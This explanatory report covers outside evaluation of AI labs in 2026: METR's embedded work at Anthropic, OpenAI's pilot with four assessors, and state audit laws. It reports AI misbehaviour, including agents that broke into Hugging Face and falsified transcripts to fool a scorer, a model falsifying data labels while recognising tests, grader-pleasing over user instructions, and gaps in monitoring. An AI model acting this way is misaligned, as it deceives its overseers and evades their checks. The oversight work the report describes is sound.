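METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table and notes elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the secret. From the table, readers can tell that the published evidence isn't the whole case. Someone who finds the index unconvincing, for example, knows that METR had other grounds but can't tell how strong they were. METR wrote that people would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

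Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster. People who worry that AI is developing too quickly have some reason to accept that argument, but Anthropic would have a commercial motive to keep the details secret even if they posed no danger.

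The assessment illustrates why Cotra wants evaluators to publish their evidence, since even METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. Mowshowitz prefers a redacted report to none, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. A less drastic option, which would reveal the secrets to only a few more people, would be for Anthropic to show the full version to a second evaluator, who could then say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

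### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR had more to publish about a narrower disagreement. Anthropic released its second Risk Report on 14 August. According to a blog summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the 186-page report rates the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because the company's best tests of research tasks had become too easy for its models.

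METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on the same day as the acceleration assessment and relied on the same access. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In the public Risk Report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that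 "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The two versions don't contradict each other, but someone who read only the public one would have thought Anthropic was safely below the threshold, when the company privately thought it might already have passed it. Only an evaluator with both versions could have noticed the difference. In its share-offering documents of early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

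METR had less material to work from in its earlier reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material. METR considered the exercise a big improvement on earlier outside scrutiny, but warned that a developer could probably game such a review if it wanted to.

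In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, from 11 February and 3 March. Anthropic was still revising the report, and METR expected the public version to eventually resemble the later one. METR listed the differences between the two so readers could see which of its objections applied to the text Anthropic originally published.

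METR separately reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026. Anthropic had concluded, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had mainly considered whether AI could fully automate research, overlooking the possibility that AI could dangerously accelerate research well before that point.

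METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests, that the model couldn't do the research in question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to withhold the non-public evidence it relied on.

In the spring, METR had urged Anthropic to report other signs of progress that would give earlier warning than a survey. In the autumn, METR was able to examine such signs directly as part of its own research, which would have been much harder if it had still depended on what Anthropic chose to put in a document.

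The change applied to only one of two METR reviews of the same Risk Report. Two weeks before METR's November review, Jurkovic and colleagues published a review of the section on misalignment, which they described as relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do the review before Anthropic announced its new terms, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. The November review deserves more weight because METR could compare Anthropic's claims with extensive internal data.

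### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay appeared on 16 September, a few days after Amodei's pledge and before Anthropic published its terms.

Gyges starts with METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant with a close personal relationship to someone at the audited company would normally have to step aside. Gyges suspects that METR could not meet this standard.

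The objections about money are more mixed. Gyges estimates that AI companies give METR free tokens worth millions of dollars, money METR would have to find elsewhere if the companies stopped. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a RAND Corporation programme back to Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the grant would end up at METR but admits having no proof, so the grant mainly shows how hard it is to find donors in this field who have no connection to Anthropic.

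METR is also much smaller than Anthropic. It has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. This matters more for the pledge than for the acceleration assessment, because two or three people can study one question for eleven weeks, but six could not check every safety commitment, monitor every important training run, and report incidents across the whole company.

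Gyges's last objection is that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, took the pledge to mean permanent access, but a company's promise is much easier to withdraw than a legal duty. Amodei's comparison with banking fails on this point, because bank supervisors work for a government and a bank can't send them away for writing an unwelcome report. Karpf similarly objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has since proposed principles for legislation as well as voluntary steps.

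METR has been open about most of these ties. On its website, it lists the companies it has worked with and says that they have provided access and tokens. Its staff's social ties are publicly known largely because METR published them.

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information would help malicious people or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators like METR to understand its systems nearly as well as it does and to publish reasoned conclusions. It also wants them to hold no equity in Anthropic and not depend on it financially or operationally. Evaluators need to know how tests can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. Few people have that knowledge, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at AI companies.

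METR's criticism of the two Risk Reports is some evidence of its independence from Anthropic. METR said publicly that Anthropic had counted a survey answer wrongly, had not adequately supported a reassuring conclusion, and had plausibly crossed a threshold without saying so. The acceleration finding is a poor test of independence, since Amodei had already said that AI was advancing much faster and was calling for a slowdown. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was also preparing to sell its shares to the public that month, and some investors may have welcomed the news that its models were improving twice as fast.

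METR has therefore shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public. Nobody yet knows what it would do if a finding put a launch at risk and Anthropic hinted that the team might have to leave. A contract could weaken that threat by guaranteeing a notice period and letting METR publish its account of why its access ended. Gyges proposes that METR also hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result, which METR could do without Anthropic's permission.

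## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

On 16 November 2026, a month after METR's team began working inside Anthropic, OpenAI announced that it would host staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls this a pilot. Each of the four has a much narrower job than METR has at Anthropic.

On 12 September, in response to Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes several people who think the pilot falls far short of that.

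### What each assessor will examine

Apollo is to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align and control them or their successors. For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models, released and unreleased, along with training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers who could explain them. Apollo plans to publish two reports.

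METR will study OpenAI's largest training run so far to use reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. It will look for misbehaviour, including any that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR can test checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from the run and read records of what the model did. It sets its own priorities within the run and the agreed access, whereas its Hugging Face investigation was limited to seven agreed questions. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that it and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring, following a similar exercise shortly before.

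Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases. Reviewing OpenAI's tests may be more useful than running another outside test, because OpenAI's system cards rely far more on the company's own results than on anyone else's.

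Goodfire develops tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will use these tools to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use the results to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Goodfire also has unusual ties to the industry. Anthropic is an investor, and Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal counts in its favour, but Goodfire could still accept a later offer, and its findings could affect the price.

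OpenAI said in 2025 that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers their computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR takes no money from AI companies.

| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developer, and would safeguards catch them? | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | How did a model misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Do OpenAI's alignment tests capture the behaviour they should? |
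| Staff and time | Six people for four months | Interpretability researchers, in a continuing collaboration | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, training records and monitoring systems | Model internals | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents |
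| Payment | OpenAI's policy is to offer it | OpenAI's policy is to offer it | None, as a general rule | None |
| Main audience | The public | OpenAI's researchers | The public, under the programme's general aim | The public, with a fuller version for a board committee |

### Testing four safety claims

Apollo Research has published the most about its method. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. This has an advantage over a general search for problems because the developer must commit in advance to claims that the evidence could contradict.

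Apollo Research plans to assess four claims at OpenAI. According to its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely.

The first claim is that **training did not incentivise subversion**. Apollo could support it by searching the training tasks widely and finding none in which a model scored higher by disabling a check or hiding what it had done. Apollo would also have to find that the model did not become more likely to do these things from one checkpoint to the next. A set of tasks that repeatedly rewarded tampering would refute the claim.

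Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI that gives reason to look for subversion. That work found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions, and even over what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. Pleasing a grader isn't subversion, but it could lead to subversion if the model expects a high score for fooling the people who oversee it.

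The second claim is that **strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion**. Red teaming means deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. One clear case that Apollo could reproduce would refute the claim. It is harder to support, because a test that finds nothing may have been too weak, or the model may have recognised that it was being tested.

Apollo had this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it tested for three days before the September release. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned that it might be in a test in 41–51% of samples. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* says that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. With four months and a series of checkpoints, Apollo could check whether misbehaviour fell before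 or after the model learned to recognise tests. It could also run the same tests on a model trained to misbehave. If the tests failed to expose that model, a clean result for the real one would be little evidence that it was aligned.

The third claim, that **models have not attempted subversion during internal use**, is the most sweeping. A single confirmed attempt would refute it, but no sample of records could fully establish it. If Apollo read n randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts, the highest true rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, would be about

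3 / n

Suppose OpenAI's staff had used agents for 10 million tasks, and Apollo checked 30,000 of them and found no attempts. The limit would be one in 10,000, so there could still have been 1,000 attempts. That also assumes Apollo would recognise every attempt it read. Transcripts that OpenAI's monitors have flagged are a better place to look for a counterexample, but checking them wouldn't show what the monitors missed.

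The answer also depends on what counts as internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified some of their own transcripts to fool a scorer. Because they did so during an evaluation, OpenAI could say that no model had attempted subversion in internal use, which might surprise a reader who had followed the incident. Apollo would need to settle such definitions before looking at the evidence.

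The fourth claim is that **the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable**. Apollo could support this by showing that monitors and human readers catch nearly all known examples, and that models can't plan anything complicated without writing it down. A model that subverted a safeguard while its written reasoning looked innocent would count strongly against the claim.

In its October article, Apollo worded this claim more strictly, saying that such reasoning "would be detected". Reasoning is detectable if a careful reader could spot it, but whether anyone would spot it depends on which transcripts the monitors cover and what happens after an alert. For example, OpenAI's monitoring of its agents' reasoning was not running before the July break-in, so even legible plans would have gone unnoticed. OpenAI says Apollo's task includes testing whether its safeguards would detect subversion,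 so Apollo may test both versions of the claim.

The claims are connected. If the fourth is false, an apparently clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third. So it makes sense that Apollo plans to report on training incentives first and cover the other three claims together in its second report.

### Whom the assessors can talk to

OpenAI must review and approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want this power before letting outsiders see its unreleased models, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a tough critic. Transluce could reduce that worry by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down and on which of the three grounds.

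OpenAI also controls which employees the assessors talk to. NPR reports that Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people.

This rule makes it harder for an employee to raise a concern in confidence. Someone who suspects that a manager ignored a warning would first have to tell the company about the conversation. Only weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over sharing information with outsiders. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Von Arx thought that only two of the four assessors could really talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

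Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an employee mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's records and report any it found without needing an attestation. If it had no access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the employee's account. If OpenAI refused, readers would know that it had declined to confirm something, but perhaps not what.

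Some rule like this makes sense because employees can be wrong about work outside their own team, and a formal company statement is better evidence than a casual remark. A formal statement also puts the company on record, so it could be embarrassed later if the statement was false. But some of the most useful facts in the Hugging Face investigation came from remarks that OpenAI's staff had volunteered. Under Apollo's terms, the investigators would have needed OpenAI's agreement or separate proof to publish them.

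### What they can publish

Apollo and Transluce write their own reports. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information, which may include the evidence for a conclusion. It can't ask Apollo to remove something merely because it is unfavourable. These terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, which required its written approval before an evaluator could publish.

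Transluce also agreed not to publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This restriction may matter more than the redactions. If the internal model deceived its testers in 20% of trials and a released one did so in 2%, the public report could give only the second figure, and readers might conclude that OpenAI's tests had little deception to catch.

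This undercuts a main reason for working inside a company, which is to examine models before customers get them. OpenAI has some commercial reason to keep an unreleased model secret, but it could protect its plans by withholding the model's name and exact scores. METR used Anthropic's unreleased models in a published estimate of how fast the company was progressing.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings, so managers can't keep a worrying result about an internal model from the people who oversee them. This helps the public only if the committee acts on the findings. The arrangement would be more reassuring if the committee also published a short response to each report.

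If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact at the company. It can then take the matter to executives and the same committee, and can also approach the committee directly. This is better than appealing to the manager who made the original decision, but every step is still within OpenAI. An outside arbitrator, chosen by both sides in advance, would give the assessors a stronger position.

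OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", a practice from computer security in which the finder of a flaw gives the company time to fix it before publishing. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked for such time in September, in one of seven principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that training has rewarded deception, because outsiders can't use that finding to attack anyone and customers may want to know about it before they rely on the model.

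OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an evaluator and the company it assesses, so that nobody writes a report while hoping for a job there. AEF-1's checklist doesn't cover this problem. Such moves happen in this small field. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo, according to Korbak and colleagues. The value of a cooling-off period depends on its length and on whether it covers the senior people who approve a report as well as the staff on site.

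Perhaps the most valuable term is the right to disclose these limits, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under, the questions it couldn't assess, and how redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will give more detail about its access by reporting what it asked for, what OpenAI granted or refused, and what difference that made.

This right stops readers from mistaking a partial assessment for a complete one, though it doesn't give them the missing evidence. If Transluce reported that OpenAI's tests worked well but that the company had refused to show it the tests for manipulation, readers would know not to apply the conclusion to manipulation. OpenAI may also be less willing to refuse a reasonable request if it knows the refusal will appear in the report.

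### The distance from employee-like access

Employees can usually message any colleague, join discussions they weren't invited to, and stay long enough to learn whom to ask. OpenAI's assessors will work with selected records for a limited time and must request anything else. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

Altman's phrase was vague, however. An employee in sales may never see a training checkpoint, so the assessors will know more than many employees on some subjects. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. It is fairer to compare the assessors with an OpenAI safety researcher, and by that standard their lack of access to Slack and the limits on conversation are serious gaps.

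Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot because OpenAI chose good partners and acted voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the less specific White House Accord and did not mention Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz thinks this may mean the company is retreating to the weaker commitment, but hopes the pilot will lead to the stronger one.

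Before the agreements, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for access equivalent to an employee's. The next day, Apollo published its principles as a minimal starting point, warning that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack the necessary access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

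The resources planned for Apollo's work look respectable. Six people would work full time for four months, which is two years of labour and about four times what METR put into its acceleration study at Anthropic. Apollo's access is weaker, since OpenAI selects most of what Apollo sees. Influence over decisions is harder to judge. The terms Transluce has described guarantee that the board committee will get Transluce's findings, but they don't require OpenAI to change anything in response.

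OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. The industry has not agreed on any standards, but the AI Evaluator Forum had already published minimum conditions in September, and Apollo published its principles the same month. OpenAI could have adopted either, or explained which parts it found unworkable. There is some evidence that the relationships will deepen, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, though they haven't finalised the details.

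### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo and OpenAI publicly disagreed about what Apollo would get to see. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence a decision while talks were still under way. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already described the terms as falling short of what it thinks an embedded evaluation needs to be credible.

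The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Chen was talking about initial access, and Apollo's first stage concerns training, so OpenAI may have meant to start with a small part and add more later. But OpenAI had promised Apollo several kinds of material for that first stage alone, including unreleased models and monitoring systems. If the offer covered one part of one model's training, it was smaller than the announcement suggested. The two sides could resolve much of the disagreement by publishing the part of their agreement that defines the scope.

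Nightingale wrote in a memo that the access on offer was too limited for Apollo to assess the claims it was supposed to test. That seems right based on Meinke's description. Apollo might find that some of the training had rewarded subversion, which would refute the first claim for that model. But it could not confirm the claim without seeing the rest of the training, and it could say almost nothing about internal use.

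Meinke's complaint also shows the value of letting evaluators talk about the limits they work under. Under a stricter contract, the public might have learned of the problem months later or not at all. Complaining was risky for Apollo, which still needs OpenAI's cooperation. In early December, Apollo's list of publications included no report from the pilot, and Transluce's six weeks were just beginning.

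## American laws that license or require outside evaluators

Apollo was working at OpenAI's invitation and had to negotiate over access, since no American law yet requires a developer to admit outside evaluators. Illinois passed a law in 2026 that will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but the state will not license the auditors. Under a law California passed the same year, the state will vet evaluators and designate qualified ones as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but developers will not have to use them.

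### The two laws compared

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois was the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to add a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets out the audit in detail. The Illinois entries in the table follow the engrossed bill, the version that passed its first chamber. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the signed act, agrees with the engrossed bill on the main points. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the California law as signed.

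| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Evaluators that apply for designation | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What the evaluator examines | The risks of an AI system or model, with methods the evaluator proposes in its application | Whether the developer has followed the act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports, and how good its internal controls are |
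| Qualifications | Expertise in assessing AI risks and enough technical staff, as judged by a state agency | Demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier AI safety |
| Conflicts of interest | No operational or management dependence on the company; fees at market rates that never depend on the result | No financial interest of either side in the other; fees that never depend on the result |
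| What becomes public | The state's criteria for evaluators; evaluators also report yearly to the state on their methods, funding and governance | A summary and a redacted copy of each audit report, within 30 days |
| Penalties | Suspension or loss of designation | Up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one |
| Dates | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Signed 6 July 2026; yearly audits from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |

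### What an Illinois audit can find

An Illinois auditor will check a company mainly against the company's own promises. Each large developer must publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using models internally. The developer must then follow the framework, but the act doesn't set the thresholds or how thorough the tests should be.

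A company might promise in its framework to run a three-week test for biological risk before every release, then skip the test once to meet a launch date. The auditor would have to report and explain the material deviation, and the attorney general could sue for up to $1 million. If the company had promised only a one-day test and ran it every time, the auditor could report full compliance. Because the framework is public, critics could still read the weak promise and object to it.

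In the engrossed text, the audit covers the section on frameworks and transparency. It doesn't cover the separate duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, although a framework must describe how the company responds to incidents. Cooley describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the whole act.

The auditor is entitled to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These are ordinary precautions, but tight limits on notes could make it hard to compare thousands of pages of records.

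The act's whistleblower section has a more worrying gap, because it protects safety staff who take concerns to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but doesn't mention the auditor. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over what they had shared with outsiders, employees elsewhere may reasonably want written protection before they volunteer anything to an auditor. Other whistleblower laws may help them, but adding the auditor to the act's list would be simpler.

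The developer can redact the audit report as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. In the engrossed text, the copy sent to the agency and the attorney general is also redacted, whereas Cooley writes only that they receive "the audit report". If the final text kept the engrossed wording, a developer could withhold a passage from the attorney general as a trade secret even if the passage explained a violation.

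The Illinois act's penalties are small for the companies it covers. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest of these developers and a far smaller share for the leading ones. The European Union's maximum is 3% of global turnover. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), so they presumably found it acceptable. A damaging audit report may worry them more than the fine.

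### Why would a California developer volunteer?

SB 813 gives developers one legal reason to hire an evaluator. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, it is relevant but not conclusive that the system was audited under a standard identified by the state. An audit might therefore help a developer show it was careful. But Cooley warns that audit findings can become evidence against a company or show regulators what to investigate. A developer that expects a bad result has good reason not to commission an audit, so those that volunteer will probably have fewer problems to hide.

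The law doesn't require an IVO to publish its conclusions about any company, so the public may not learn what it finds. Its yearly report covers its methods and anything that might affect its independence. In the example of the skipped biological test, an IVO might never hear of the test, or might tell only the client about it.

California's law deals with bad evaluators better than Illinois's does. It requires the Government Operations Agency to develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO over misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. The cybersecurity provision is useful given the 2026 accidents in which agents under test attacked real targets. Illinois has no equivalent procedures and doesn't approve auditors in advance.

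Much depends on the criteria the agency writes. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are feasible, but their employers would benefit from criteria that are easy to meet. The agency is a general administrative department, but an earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have set up a specialised AI standards and safety commission.

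### The auditor registry, the pilots and Congress

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates anyone who sells an AI audit for compliance with California law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date unregistered auditors may not offer or carry out such audits. Members of the public can report misconduct through the registry. The state can remove auditors who break the rules and refer them to the attorney general.

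AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking, negotiating or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, a conflict that AEF-1's checklist missed. The METR evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic during an assessment would have broken this rule if the assessment had counted as an audit under state law, but it probably would not have. An earlier draft also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version instead requires only that auditors have no relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules under certain conditions, presumably because their profession already has its own.

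*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists the other main measures and their status in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | A pilot with up to five IVOs, which assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state; approval can support a company's case in a civil suit |
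| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | A study of whether IVOs would be feasible and useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | A voluntary licence for IVOs that are independent of the AI industry |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Discussion draft in Congress, June 2026 | Audits of frontier models every six months by federally licensed IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Compulsory assessment of very large developers every six months by federally licensed IVOs |

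The federal proposals combine two measures that California and Illinois keep separate. The government would license evaluators, and those evaluators would audit developers on a schedule. Under the Great American draft, the licences would come mainly from CAISI, the federal centre that also tests models. CAISI has a small budget and would need more staff before it could also assess evaluators' competence.

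The Great American draft would also override some state AI laws. Illinois can let developers comply with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law requires equivalent audits and incident reports.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that open-ended liability discourages evaluators from entering the field, and reports that Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence considers legal protection for them one of the most useful things a law could provide. But immunity this broad would also cover carelessness, so a customer harmed by a system that an evaluator had carelessly approved might have no claim against the evaluator. A cap on damages would make entering the field less risky while leaving evaluators some reason to be thorough.

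### Who should pay?

Both state laws let the company under assessment choose and pay its evaluator, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The evaluator still has a reason to please the client, because it wants to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator earns $1 million a year for auditing one developer and normally has a 90% chance of renewing the contract each year. It can expect about nine more audits. If a harsh report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 50%, it can expect only five, so the report costs it $4 million in expected revenue.

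Credit rating agencies faced the same pressure before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate securities, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency would go to another. Investors relied on ratings that hid the risk of the underlying mortgages.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Illinois's ban on financial interests doesn't clearly cover an auditor that also sells consulting to the developer. Kalkar and colleagues don't want IVOs to sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

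If donors fund evaluators, the companies being evaluated don't have to pay them. METR works this way, though it accepts free use of models. The sums needn't be enormous. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit lasting months would cost at least $1 million, so ten a year at that minimum would cost $10 million. But Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a whole field. Donors can lose interest or favor some risks over others, and many donors in AI have their own ties to the companies. Financial auditing offers no real model for donor funding, since companies ordinarily pay for their own audits.

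**A pooled industry fund** would stop AI companies from choosing and directly paying their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each contribute about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors, who would rotate after a set period, as auditors of listed companies must in Britain. If an audit cost $1 million, each company's contribution would pay for at least ten a year.

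A voluntary fund is weak because companies can stop contributing. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals over posts on Meta's platforms, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trustees, not Meta, must consent before a member's contract ends. The board can therefore contradict Meta safely for a while, but it still needs Meta to put more money into the trust.

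**A levy** solves that problem by making payment compulsory. American public companies and brokers must pay fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. The federal securities regulator approves the board's budget. The fees pay for oversight of the auditors, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. Drug companies' fees to the US Food and Drug Administration are a closer precedent, since they help pay for the review of the companies' own products.

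Illinois already has a small levy of the first sort, which makes large developers share the state's cost of administering the act but doesn't pay for audits. Extending it to audits would need legislation and a fair way to set the fees. A flat fee would be trivial for the largest companies but heavy for a developer just above the revenue threshold, so Kalkar and colleagues favour a sliding scale that also reflects the complexity of the work.

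**Assignment by a regulator** can prevent a company from choosing its own evaluator while still requiring it to pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. For this to work with AI, the regulator needs enough expertise to choose well and enough evaluators to choose from. The regulator could also favour evaluators who share the government's politics.

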